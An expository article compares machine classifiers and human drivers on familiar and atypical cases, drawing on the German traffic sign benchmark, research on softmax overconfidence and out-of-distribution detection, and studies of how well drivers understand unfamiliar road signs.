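# Complementary strengths and weaknesses of AI systems and humans in decision tasks

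## How machines and people learn to decide, and what makes a case atypical

Machine-learning systems now do many jobs that used to need a person's judgement, such as reading road signs, estimating whether a defendant will return to court, and choosing moves in board games. On cases like the ones they learned from, they are often more accurate and more consistent than people. On unusual cases, people can do better. Suppose a driver and an automated car travel the same motorway. The car reads every speed-limit sign, and the driver misses two. An hour later, they each come to a board on which a road crew has painted by hand "Road gone, use field", with an arrow. The driver has never seen such a sign, but she reads it, notices the tyre tracks through the open gate, and turns into the field. The car's software learned from thousands of photographs of standard signs, none of which resemble this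 board, so it may mistake the board for an advertisement or for an official sign of roughly the same shape and colour.

Both of them faced a *decision task*, in which a person or a machine must choose one answer or action based on the information in a case. The machine's *training data* are the examples its engineers used to build it. A *familiar case* closely resembles many of the examples the decider has learned from, as the speed-limit signs do. An *atypical case* has few or no close matches among those examples, or has a decisive feature that they lack. A stop sign strapped to the back of a moving lorry is atypical in the second sense, because almost everything in the picture matches thousands of training photographs but the one detail that matters does not.

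Whether a case is atypical therefore depends on the decider. The painted board is stranger to the car than to the woman, who has read many handwritten notices. Being atypical is also different from being hard. Anyone may misread a standard sign in thick fog, even though the sign is familiar. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about hospital patients, who arrive with different combinations of tests. Some combinations carry so little information about the outcome that even the best possible model would often be wrong. So a high error rate in a group of cases doesn't prove that the machine learned that group badly.

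The *long tail* is the many kinds of atypical case that are rare individually but not collectively. How much of driving belongs to it depends on how it is defined, but *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides one good measurement. The team searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs from Waymo, a company that runs driverless cars. An automatic filter looked for construction zones, animals or furniture on the road, special vehicles, sudden cut-ins and similar events, and kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then discarded about 70% of those miles, leaving about 0.03% of the total. The count omits unusual events that the filter's rules didn't cover. It also measures how rare these scenes are on the road, not in any system's training data. Some of them become familiar to Waymo's cars once the company collects them and trains on them.

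The last term is *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is used on. New kinds of cases may appear, or only the proportions may change, as when a hospital starts ordering a different mix of tests.

### Training by average error

A typical sign reader is a *classifier*, a system that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Engineers train it on many photographs, each labeled with its correct class. Given a photograph, a neural network returns a probability for each class, using internal numbers called parameters that start as random values. The probability it gives to its own answer is its *confidence*, which may or may not match how often it is right. A formula called the loss then computes a penalty, which is larger when the correct class got a lower probability. Calculus gives the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter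 to reduce the penalty. The software averages the gradient over a batch of examples, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this with further batches many thousands of times. Because the list of classes is fixed, the finished classifier has to choose one of them even for a sign that belongs to none, and it may do so with high confidence.

What this procedure pushes down is the average penalty over all the examples. Penalties and wrong answers are different things, but they mostly fall together, and the arithmetic is easier to follow with wrong answers. Split the examples into familiar and atypical ones, and the average comes apart like this:

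average error = (share of familiar cases × error rate on them) + (share of atypical cases × error rate on them)

Konti and colleagues write the same sum for their groups of patients, weighting each group's loss by its share of the data. They conclude that training on the average loss favours the larger groups and neglects the rest.

Suppose 1% of the examples are atypical, and a change to the parameters would cut the error rate on them from 40% to 20%. The average error would fall by 0.2 percentage points. A change that cut the error rate on familiar cases from 0.5% to 0.3% would lower the average by almost exactly as much. The procedure does not favour the first change over the second, although the first turns a poor performance into a middling one and the second is barely noticeable. A change that corrected ten atypical photographs but caused errors on eleven familiar ones would count as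 making the system worse.

Rarity also makes the training signal noisy. If 1% of examples are atypical and each batch holds 100, more than a third of the batches contain no atypical example. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, analyzed this problem for a car that has to learn from crashes and near misses, which may turn up once in a million samples. They assume that ordinary driving adds only random scatter to the training step, and that this scatter averages to zero. The estimated direction of the step is still correct on average. But if ρ is the share of critical events, the variance of the estimate is at least 1/ρ times what it would be without the ordinary samples' contributions, which means at least a million times for one event in a million.

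The size of that factor depends on a second assumption, that a sample's squared contribution to the gradient is unrelated to whether the sample is critical. Liu and Feng defend this mainly for the start of training, when the parameters are random. But at that stage the network still has a lot to learn from ordinary driving, so the two assumptions are hard to reconcile, and the figure of a million is best taken as showing the direction of the effect. The obvious fix is to train on the critical events alone, but then someone must decide which events those are. Liu and Feng point out that crashes are not enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses.

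The gap between average and rare cases appears in real data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained an image network to tell blond hair from dark in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387, or 0.85%, showed blond men. A person's sex helps predict hair colour in most of the photographs but is misleading for blond men. On new photographs the network was right 94.8% of the time overall, but only 41.1% of the time on the worst of the four combinations of sex and hair colour, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

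On the training photographs, the same network had scored 99.9% even in its worst group. A network this large can fit every example it has, including rare ones, and after that, minimizing the average loss hardly changes it. But what it had fitted did not carry over to new photographs of the same kind. Sagawa and colleagues tried minimizing the loss of the worst group instead of the average, and accuracy in that group on new photographs stayed at 41.1%. Then they added a strong penalty that kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly. With the penalty, training on the worst group gave 86.7% accuracy in that group on new photographs, compared with 37.8% for training on the average. Overall accuracy was about two points lower with worst-group training.

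So the failure comes partly from the small weight of rare cases and partly from having few examples to generalise from. The repair also depends on knowing which groups to protect. Sagawa and colleagues knew this in advance and had labelled every training photograph accordingly, but nobody can list the groups for the many rare kinds of road sign.

### How people come to the same case

The driver could make sense of the painted board without having seen many others like it. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which draws on psychology and computer science, attributes this kind of ability to the breadth of human experience and to how people interpret it. A model typically learns from many instances of one task, each described by the same fixed set of facts, while a person can also draw on a lifetime of other experience. The driver has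 seen floods, farm gates and road crews, and she knows why a crew would paint a board. Beliefs about causes let people learn something new from one or two examples, whereas most models need large samples and perform worse under distribution shift, when new cases differ from the training data.

Rastogi and colleagues see people's readiness to infer causes as only partly an advantage, because it also leads them to faulty conclusions from thin evidence. A model with a large dataset will sometimes draw a sounder conclusion. They also list two differences between people and machines that have nothing to do with learning. A person may know something about the case that the machine doesn't, as when a doctor can see how ill a patient looks. A person may also have a different goal, as when a banker cares about keeping a client as well as about the risk of default. Either difference may explain a finding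 that people beat a machine on atypical cases.

The contrast also fits a classifier trained for a single task better than it fits a *vision-language model*, which is trained on images and text together and can reason about a picture in words. Such a model's training data includes floods and handwriting too.

### Ten thousand decisions

A hypothetical example illustrates how this might matter in practice. A machine and a person each make the same 10,000 decisions, 1% of which are atypical. The machine errs on 0.5% of the familiar cases and 40% of the atypical ones, while the person errs on 2% and 10%, respectively.

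The machine then makes about 50 errors on the 9,900 familiar cases and 40 on the 100 atypical ones, about 90 in all. The person makes 198 and 10, or 208 in all. If one of them had to decide every case, the machine would be the better choice, with less than half the person's errors. But if each case could go to whichever decider is better at its kind, the total would fall to about 60, with 50 errors from the machine on familiar cases and 10 from the person on atypical ones.

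These totals depend heavily on the 1% share of atypical cases. The machine's error rate is 1.5 percentage points lower than the person's on familiar cases and 30 points higher on atypical ones. If q is the share of atypical cases, their overall error rates are equal when 1.5 × (1 − q) = 30 × q, which gives q = 1.5/31.5, or about 4.8%. The machine makes fewer errors than the person only when the share of atypical cases is below that.

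| Share of atypical cases | Machine's errors | Person's errors | Errors if each case goes to the better decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54 | 201 | 51 |
| 1% | 90 | 208 | 60 |
| 4.8% | 238 | 238 | 95 |
| 10% | 445 | 280 | 145 |

Whether the machine or the person does better here depends on the mix of ordinary and atypical cases. A test set of ordinary cases favours the machine, and a set of puzzles designed to be strange favours the person, even if the ability of each stays the same. Distribution shift can also change the mix once the machine is in use. If the share of atypical cases rises from 1% to 10%, this machine's errors rise from 90 to 445, even though its software is unchanged.

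The example counts all errors equally, although missing a stop sign is more serious than misreading a parking notice. Its result also depends on the machine's 40% error rate on atypical cases. If a better machine erred on only 10% of them, as the person does, there would be no crossing point, and the machine would make fewer errors on any mix that included typical cases. Measurements are needed to establish whether real machines still do much worse than people on atypical cases, and on which tasks.

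### Lists of strengths, from 1951 and 2023

People divided work between humans and machines long before machines learned from examples. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the design of air traffic control, in which he and nine co-authors listed what humans and machines each did better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list's eleven entries, which are slightly shortened below.

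| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
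| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Parts of the 1951 Fitts list still hold. It assigned routine work to machines and improvisation to people, which is close to the division between familiar and atypical cases. Other entries look odd now. The list credited people with perceiving patterns and reasoning inductively, but a sign classifier perceives patterns, and learning a rule from examples is induction. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) found that people now believe machines surpass humans in detection, perception and long-term memory, all of which the list assigned to humans. That finding is about opinion, and Fitts and his co-authors had already warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

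De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a simple, general scientific theory that explains which jobs engineers have automated, but they do not recommend it as a method for designing systems. They answer critics including Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who reject the premise that people and computers have fixed strengths. Dekker and Woods argue that a new machine changes what the people around it are good and bad at, often in ways nobody planned.

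In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) compare the strengths and weaknesses of algorithms and people. In their account, algorithms are fast, consistent and cheap to copy, never get bored, and can weigh more information than a person could. But algorithms are also brittle. They may do well on tasks close to those their developers had in mind and fail after a minor change of task or context. They rely on stand-ins for what people want to measure, handle contested norms badly, and have trouble with rare situations because the training data consists mostly of common ones. People can make exceptions to a rule when they should, apply a principle from one field to another, and give reasons, though they may make up some of those reasons afterwards. They are also slow, expensive, biased and inconsistent, and they get tired and hungry.

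Crootof and colleagues use a kangaroo to illustrate human flexibility. They argue that a driver who meets one on the road at night would not fail to steer around it merely because she had never seen one. The argument is persuasive, but it rests on plausibility, not crash data. It also considers only one cause of failure, unfamiliarity. A driver may still hit the kangaroo because it is dark or she is half asleep, and a machine that has no category for the animal may still brake for a large object in its lane.

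Crootof and colleagues argue against assigning jobs directly from such a list, partly because people whom lawmakers appoint to catch a machine's errors often miss them. They call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after "men are better at, machines are better at". Both lists are hypotheses that can be tested in driving, bail decisions and the game of Go, and an entry can hold in one of these and fail in another.

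### When a person and a machine together do better than either

The 60 errors in the invented example are an instance of *complementarity*, the result that a person and a machine together make fewer errors than either makes alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state the condition formally. On a given set of cases with known answers, add up the errors of the person alone, of the machine alone, and of the two together. There is complementarity if

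joint error < the smaller of (person's error, machine's error)

To pass the test, a team must make fewer errors than the better of the two deciders makes alone. With 1% atypical cases, the person alone makes 208 errors and the machine alone makes 90, so a team that made 150 would clearly improve on the person but still fail. Ferrario and colleagues note that the two may exchange information and settle on an answer that neither gave at first, instead of sending each case to one decider or the other, so a team could make even fewer than 60 errors.

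Sorting the cases gets the team to 60 errors only if the sorter identifies every atypical case before anyone has decided it. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the sorter identifies only half of the atypical cases and also sends the person one familiar case in ten by mistake. Her decisions on the 50 atypical cases prevent 15 errors, but her decisions on the 990 familiar cases add almost 15, because she is less accurate than the machine on those. The team ends at about 89 errors, which barely passes the test, and the person has had to look at more than a thousand cases.

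Ferrario and colleagues object that the definition does not measure how large the gain is or what it took to achieve. The definition is also relative, so a person and a machine that both decide badly can meet it by deciding slightly less badly together. Checking whether they meet it requires the right answers, which are known only afterwards, if at all. At the moment of decision, neither the driver nor the car can look up whether the other would get the case in front of them right.

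## Familiar signs: the German traffic sign benchmark

A research group in Bochum, Germany, retrospectively compared people and machines on the same photographs of familiar road signs. Road signs suit people because their designers chose colours, shapes and symbols that a driver can read at a glance. Until 2011, computer programs had not matched human readers. At a contest that summer, a committee of neural networks that decided jointly made 54 errors per 10,000 signs, an accuracy of 99.46%. People averaged 116 errors per 10,000, an accuracy of 98.84%. The group published enough detail to show where the committee's advantage came from.

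### The pictures and the contest

For *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues recorded about ten hours of video from a car in daylight in March, October and November 2010. They cut out 144,769 pictures of 2,416 physical signs and sorted them into 70 classes. The camera had captured each sign many times as the car approached, first small and low-resolution, later large and often blurred. The group dropped any sign with fewer than 30 pictures, then any class with fewer than nine signs, and kept 30 evenly spaced pictures of each remaining sign. That left 51,840 pictures in 43 classes.

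These rules removed 27 of the 70 classes, essentially for being rare, which eliminated much of the long tail before training. Each remaining class had at least 270 pictures, but class sizes still varied, and speed limits made up about a third of the collection. Three quarters of the pictures were available for training, and the other 12,630 formed the final test. All 30 pictures of a given physical sign went into the same set, so a network could not score well by recognising individual signs it had seen in training.

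More than 20 teams entered an online round of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) competition, held on 19–21 January 2011 according to GTSRB's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)*. In *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues acknowledge that the website scored entries immediately and that a few teams submitted so many variants that they were in effect tuning their programs to the test pictures. The organisers introduced a limit of ten entries and used unpublished pictures for the final, which they held at a conference in San Jose.

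### Measuring the people

For the final, 32 people each classified about 400 randomly chosen test pictures. The screen showed the original picture, an enlarged copy, and an enlarged copy with more contrast, and the person clicked one of 43 buttons. Stallkamp and colleagues mention no time limit. Only one person classified each picture, so the figure of 98.84% is an average over people who saw different pictures, and some of them may have been given harder ones.

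To remove that element of luck, the group gave eight people the same 500 pictures and asked the best of them to classify the whole test set over several sessions. This person scored 99.22%, or 78 errors per 10,000. The committee made fewer than half as many errors as the average person, but only about 30% fewer than the best person.

It was also the only machine in the final to beat the average person. Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun's single convolutional network scored 98.31%, and a "random forest", in which 500 decision trees vote, scored 96.14%. Yet in the January round, Sermanet and LeCun's entry had beaten the people by 98.97% to 98.81%, according to *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks* (LeCun, 2011). (The organisers' table prints the human score as 99.81%, apparently a slip.) Some of the 36 people in that round said they had clicked by accident, because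 the program jumped to the next picture after every click.

### How the committee works

The winning team came from IDSIA, a Swiss research institute. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) describes a committee of 25 convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters.

Such a network takes pictures of 48 × 48 pixels. The first layer has 100 filters, each with a 7 × 7 grid of weights for every colour channel. At every position, the software multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the results, so the output is high wherever the filter's pattern, such as a red edge, occurs. The next layer divides this output into 2 × 2 blocks and keeps only the largest value in each, which makes the exact position of the pattern matter less. Two more rounds of these two steps combine small patterns into larger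 ones, such as the curve of a digit. The last layers convert the result into the 43 class probabilities.

The team prepared five versions of the training pictures, the originals and four with differently adjusted contrast, and trained five networks on each version from different random starting values. The committee's probability for a class is the plain average over the networks:

P(class) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₂₅) / 25

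Suppose, with invented numbers, that three networks process a blurred "80" sign. Two assign "80" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the third assigns it 0.1, and each assigns the remaining probability to "30". The averages are 0.47 for "80" and 0.53 for "30", so one very confident network can outweigh two moderately confident ones. With 25 networks, a single network's mistake affects the average much less, but averaging cannot correct an error that most of the networks share. Across their image tasks, Cireşan and colleagues found that combining networks cut the error rate by 30–40%.

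The training data explain much of the rest. Cireşan and colleagues report 26,640 training pictures, an average of about 620 per class. These showed each kind of sign near and far, in sun and shade, and at various angles. The software also randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled the pictures on every pass, so the networks hardly ever processed exactly the same picture twice. As a result, most test pictures differed from the training pictures only in ways that training had already covered.

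In the January round, a program that labelled each test picture by its three nearest neighbours in the training data, compared by their edges, scored only about 74%, so looking up the most similar pictures would not have been enough. Training adjusts a network's weights so that its answer depends little on brightness and heavily on the stroke that separates a 3 from an 8. But parts of the task did not require learned features, since LeCun reports that random ones gave 97.33%.

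### Which signs each of them misread

Stallkamp and colleagues give the accuracy for each kind of sign, from which these error rates follow.

| Kind of sign | Committee | Best person | Average of 32 people | Sermanet and LeCun's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 0.53% | 1.68% | 2.37% | 1.39% |
| Other prohibitions | 0.07% | 0.13% | 0.07% | 0.13% |
| End of a restriction | 0.28% | 1.11% | 1.11% | 5.56% |
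| Mandatory (blue) | 0.11% | 0% | 0.28% | 2.82% |
| Danger (triangular) | 0.93% | 0.79% | 1.33% | 1.97% |
| Unique shapes, such as stop | 0.78% | 0% | 0% | 1.37% |

The committee won overall because of speed-limit signs, which made up about a third of the test. The percentages imply that it misread roughly 22 of them, the best person 71, and the 32 people between them 100. On all the other signs together, the committee did about as well as the 32 people, with about 46 errors to their 47, but worse than the best person, who made about 28.

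People had trouble with speed limits mainly in small pictures, where the digits blur together. They also mixed up danger signs that have similar symbols, such as the exclamation mark and the traffic light, or the winding road and the leaping deer. Their accuracy rose steadily with picture size, and the best person made no errors on signs larger than 45 pixels. The machines did worse again on the very largest pictures, possibly because the car's movement had blurred or doubled the sign in the image.

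The committee's errors had other causes. One diamond-shaped right-of-way sign accounted for more than 15% of them, because about half of its pictures were so overexposed that the yellow centre had almost vanished. Reflections and graffiti caused a few more, and two pictures were badly centred. Stallkamp and colleagues note that people read such pictures easily.

The lead over the best person was also fragile, because two or three more signs like the overexposed diamond would have erased it. The group calculated a p-value of 0.014 for the difference, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. But the calculation treats all 12,630 pictures as independent, when they show only about 420 physical signs.

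Did the committee and the best person fail on the same pictures? Stallkamp and colleagues give no count, but their significance test, McNemar's test, allows an estimate. It uses only the pictures that one of the two got right and the other got wrong. If b is the number that only the person misread and c the number that only the committee misread, the usual statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

The published p-value corresponds to a test statistic of about 6.08. The person made about 98 errors and the committee 68, a difference of 30. Dividing the square of that difference by the statistic gives about 148 pictures that only one of them misread. The remaining 18 of their 166 combined errors come from about nine pictures that both misread. Other common versions of the test put this overlap between about five and fifteen pictures. The person and the committee mostly failed on different pictures,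 so someone who always knew which of them to trust could have cut the errors from the committee's 68 to about nine.

The committee's confidence helps somewhat with that choice. Cireşan and colleagues found that its confidence was usually low when it was wrong, and that its second choice was correct in over 80% of those cases. Setting aside the 1% of pictures with the lowest confidence reduced the error rate to 0.24%, and setting aside 6.67% left only one error. They worked out these cut-offs on the test pictures themselves, so they might work less well on new pictures. Someone would still have to read the pictures set aside.

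### What the contest left out

Each picture showed one sign, cropped from its surroundings, so neither people nor machines had to find the sign or decide whether it applied to their lane. They also saw each sign at only one moment, whereas a driver who cannot read a distant speed limit can look again a second later, when the digits look larger. A second look would remove many of the human errors that decided the contest, although a car's camera can also take more pictures.

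The group's human annotators set the correct answers by labelling the signs from the full camera images, which contain far more information than the crops. The contest therefore measured how well contestants could recover, from a small crop, what a person had seen in the whole scene.

Every picture belonged to one of a fixed set of classes, so "none of these" was never the right answer. The test pictures came from the same drives as the training pictures, with the same camera and in the same months, which limited distribution shift. Every error counted equally toward the score.

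### Later networks and wider collections

Later networks improved on the committee. A team from Seville scored 99.71%, or 29 errors per 10,000, according to the GTSRB results page. Their network includes "spatial transformers", components that learn to straighten and centre a sign before the later filters process it. *Traffic Sign Classification Using Deep Inception Based Convolutional Networks* (2015) reports 99.89% on danger signs and 99.87% on signs with unique shapes, so such networks can evidently overcome the committee's weakness on those signs. Its network has about 10.5 million parameters, compared with around 90 million for the committee.

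Scores are lower on wider collections. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, merged collections from many countries into more than a million pictures of 454 kinds of sign and compared 19 models. CLIP, a vision-language model, scored highest in the main comparison, with 95.33%, while ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, scored 92.60%. On the rarest classes, which had fewer than 40 test pictures and correspondingly few training pictures, ResNet50 fell to 83.81% and CLIP only to 92.91%. CLIP's earlier training on images and text probably helped, but it scored below 10% before the team trained it on signs.

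Zhao and colleagues also trained each model without the German benchmark or any other pictures from Germany, then tested it on the German signs. The scores ranged from 90.1% to 95.0%, so even the best model made about nine times as many errors as the committee had in 2011. These models had to choose among many more classes than the committee did, which may explain some of the gap, rather than the missing German pictures. The team compared the models only with one another, so the results don't show whether people would do better.

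## Signs that the machine or the driver has never seen

The networks in the German contest only had to deal with signs from their 43 classes, but a car on the road has to deal with others too. British roads have a sign for "Risk of grounding", a red-bordered triangle showing a long, low lorry on a hump, which warns that such a lorry may get stuck on the crest ahead. Suppose a car whose classifier was trained only on the 43 German classes comes to this sign, followed by a driver who has never seen it either. The classifier has to name one of its 43 classes, all of which are wrong. The driver may work out the meaning, guess wrongly, or admit that she doesn't know.

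### How a wrong answer gets 94% confidence

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all of them:

P(class k) = e^(score k) / (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2) + … )

Suppose a simplified classifier has only three classes, "bumpy road", "road works" and "slippery road", and gives the grounding sign scores of 4, 1 and 0. Raising e to each score gives about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by the total gives about 94%, 5% and 2% (the sum is 101% because of rounding). The classifier outputs "bumpy road" with 94% confidence, although the sign belongs to none of the three classes.

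The division makes the probabilities sum to one whatever the picture shows, so the 94% means only that "bumpy road" fits much better than the other two, not that it fits well. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −6, −9 and −10 would give the same probabilities.

When a network sorts signs into 43 classes, its output is most uncertain if it gives each class a probability of about 2.3%. Ordinary training never rewards the network for giving that output to a sign outside those classes, because every training picture belongs to one of them.

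### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, in a very common kind of network, the scores move further apart as pictures become less like the training pictures. Confidence therefore rises, when it would be more helpful for it to fall.

These networks consist largely of units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As a result, the whole network behaves like many flat pieces joined at their edges, and within each piece every class score changes at a constant rate as the input changes. If all of a picture's pixel values are multiplied by a growing number α, the input eventually stays within one piece. From then on, the gaps between the scores grow roughly in proportion to α, and softmax turns wider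 gaps into higher confidence. For example, doubling the scores 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 raises the top probability from 94% to 99.7%. For almost any starting picture, the top probability approaches 100% as α grows.

Hein and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because each pixel has a maximum brightness. So they also scaled up random noise until each of four networks classified it with 99.9% confidence, then cut the pixel values back to the valid range. Every network still classified at least 98.7% of the resulting noise images with more than 95% confidence.

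### Catching a sign that is on no list

Engineers can let a classifier decline to answer. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes the simplest rule, which is to reject any picture if the highest probability the classifier gives to any class is below a cut-off. This assumes that pictures of unknown classes get low probabilities. Low confidence predicted the committee's errors well in the German contest, but every picture in that contest showed a sign from the list. A sharp picture of the grounding sign may well get a higher probability than a blurred picture of a familiar sign.

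The wider task, called open set recognition, is to name the known classes correctly and also pick out the pictures that belong to none of them. According to *OpenOOD* (2022), which collects tests of such methods, researchers usually hide some classes during training, such as four of the ten handwritten digits, and then check whether the classifier can separate them from the rest.

Hein and colleagues instead showed their networks collections of unrelated pictures. They set the cut-off so that 95% of the familiar pictures got through, then measured how many of the unknown ones did too. They compared ordinary training with a method that also trains the network on noise and penalises it for being confident about that noise. This table gives the share of unknown pictures stopped, calculated from their figures.

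| What the network knows | Unknown pictures | Average confidence, ordinary training | Stopped, ordinary training | Stopped, with noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 65.4% | 87.9% | 99.7% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 62.6% | 68.7% |
| Ten kinds of animal and vehicle | House numbers | 80.0% | 21.7% | 88.2% |
| Ten kinds of animal and vehicle | 100 other kinds of object | 76.4% | 28.5% | 28.9% |

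The noise training helped a lot with house numbers, which look nothing like animals or vehicles. It helped little with letters, which look like digits, and almost not at all with photographs of other objects. A new road sign is more like the letters, because its designers give it the same border, colours and style of symbol as existing signs.

These 2018 results come from tests on small pictures, none of them of road signs, but they give an idea of the trade-off. Suppose a sign reader performed as in the last row and was shown 10,000 signs, of which 100 were unknown to it. It would reject about 29 of the unknown signs as unknown and give the other 71 a wrong name. It would also reject 5% of the 9,900 known signs, or 495. A car that slowed down whenever its sign reader rejected a sign would slow down for about 17 known signs for every unknown one.

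Other methods don't rely on the final probabilities alone. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* describes one that compares the pattern of activity in the layer just before the scores with the patterns typical of each known class, and rejects the picture if the distance is too great. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that in ReLU networks its probability outweighs all the others far from the training data. This prevents the runaway confidence described in the theorem of Hein and colleagues. It may not help much with the grounding sign, which is close to the training data because most of its pixels could belong to any other warning triangle.

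### What a driver has to go on

The driver also starts from what she knows. Across much of Europe, a red-bordered triangle means danger, so she can expect a hazard before she makes out the symbol, which looks like a lorry on a hump. She can read any words on a plate underneath. If she also sees a humpbacked bridge or a level crossing ahead, she may wonder why someone put a warning there and infer that a long lorry with little ground clearance could get stuck on the crest, but her hatchback could not. She can do all this without having seen the sign before, although she could make a mistake at any step.

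How well a driver understands an unfamiliar sign depends partly on its design. In *Traffic sign symbol comprehension*, Shinar, Dewar and colleagues (2003) compared drivers in Canada, Finland, Israel and Poland, including novices, older drivers and tourists. Understanding varied widely between signs, countries and groups of drivers. People did best with signs that followed the general rules of good display design: the layout matches the layout of the road, the symbol resembles the thing it stands for and fits the idea behind the message, and the design is familiar and standardised.

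Ben-Bassat, Shinar and colleagues (2021), in *Ergonomic Design Improves Cross-Cultural Road Sign Comprehension*, tested this with 805 licensed drivers in Canada, Finland, Israel, Poland and South Africa. The drivers saw 24 conventional signs and 32 alternative designs one at a time, and said in their own words what each meant. In every country, more drivers understood the alternatives that followed the design rules more closely, and they answered faster. Specialists' ratings of the designs from an earlier study correlated with the share of drivers who understood them (r = 0.61). People's apparent talent for reading new signs therefore comes partly from designers who knew what drivers would find easy to read and were not designing for classifiers.

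### How often drivers get it wrong

Most tests of understanding show people the sign without the road around it, and scores can be very low. *Eye movements and brain oscillations to symbolic safety signs with different comprehensibility* measured how well people guessed the meanings of ten signs. Five widely used signs, such as "Do not turn left", scored between 97.6% and 100%. Five newer ones scored between 2.4% and 11.3%, including the grounding sign at 2.9%. According to a published correction, three of the newer signs, including one that warns of people texting, came from a taxi trade news site, so they may never have been official. The grounding sign did come from Britain's Highway Code.

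A larger test took place in Poland, where the road authority had put up new types of sign on some motorways and expressways. Wontorczyk and Gaca (2021), in *Study on the Relationship between Drivers' Personal Characters and Non-Standard Traffic Signs*, showed 18 of these signs to 369 drivers, some recruited at petrol stations and others through companies that employ professional drivers. For each sign, the drivers said whether they had seen it before and, with no time limit, chose a meaning from five to nine options. They could also write their own answer.

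| Kind of sign | Signs tested | Drivers who chose the right meaning | Drivers who had seen the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, symbols only | 4 | 41–74% | 2–73% |
| Regulatory, symbols only | 5 | 7–72% | 4–42% |
| Regulatory, symbols and text | 5 | 8–35% | 7–56% |
| Warning, symbols and text | 4 | 8–32% | 6–19% |

An American standard requires 85% correct answers before a sign counts as understood, and none of the 18 signs came close. Wontorczyk and Gaca lowered the threshold to 60% because the signs were new, and three passed.

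For each of six signs, fewer than one driver in ten had seen it before. Between 22% and 58% of drivers chose the right meaning for these signs, with an average of about 44%. Random guessing among five to nine options would give between 11% and 20%, so people can work out some signs they have never seen. But on three of the 18 signs, only 7% or 8% answered correctly, which is worse than guessing, so something in the design must have drawn drivers towards a wrong answer. About a quarter of the drivers said they had already seen the sign that 7% got right, so seeing a sign on the road doesn't guarantee that a driver learns what it means.

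Two findings fit poorly with the idea that people understand new signs by drawing on broad experience. Drivers who covered more kilometres a year had seen more of the signs but didn't understand them significantly better. Drivers also understood signs with text much less well than signs without it. Wontorczyk and Gaca attribute this to crowding, because many of the signs with text also had several symbols, though they mention an earlier study in which added text improved understanding. They also note that their drivers had far more time than they would have had on the road. However, a questionnaire doesn't show the signs on the road, where some of their meanings might have been obvious.

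People sometimes take a sign to mean the opposite of what it does. In a survey of drivers in Turkey, more than 10% did so with five of the 30 signs tested. One was the sign for a minimum speed, which some drivers may have taken for an ordinary speed limit because it also shows a number in a circle. If so, they made much the same mistake as the classifier that labels the grounding sign "bumpy road", which was to choose the most similar familiar sign. *Investigation of the Contributory Factors to the Guessability of Traffic Signs* cites an analysis of 77 accidents which found that neglecting signs and misunderstanding them were both major human errors.

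### Models that read pictures and text

A vision-language model doesn't need a fixed list of signs. CLIP, an early example, converts a picture and each candidate phrase into lists of numbers of the same length, then picks the phrase whose numbers are most similar to the picture's. An engineer can add a class by typing "risk of grounding", without any new photographs, but CLIP still has to choose one of the phrases it is given. A model that writes its answers can instead describe a lorry on a hump, or reply that it doesn't recognise the sign.

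Three older models, CLIP, LLaVA and BLIP, did badly before Zhao and colleagues trained them on signs. CLIP got 6.6% right, LLaVA 10.6% and BLIP 14.3%, while random guessing among the 454 classes would score about 0.2%. Adding a description of each sign's typical surroundings and the rule it stands for raised the scores only to between 9.7% and 17.5%. After training on the signs with these descriptions, all three models reached about 95% or more.

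One of the team's results suggests that this training taught the models to match pictures to particular wording rather than to the meaning of the signs. A CLIP model trained on the class names alone scored 95.5%, but its score dropped to 67.4% when the researchers added the descriptions to the names during the test. Explaining the classes more fully should not make signs harder to recognise for anyone who understands them.

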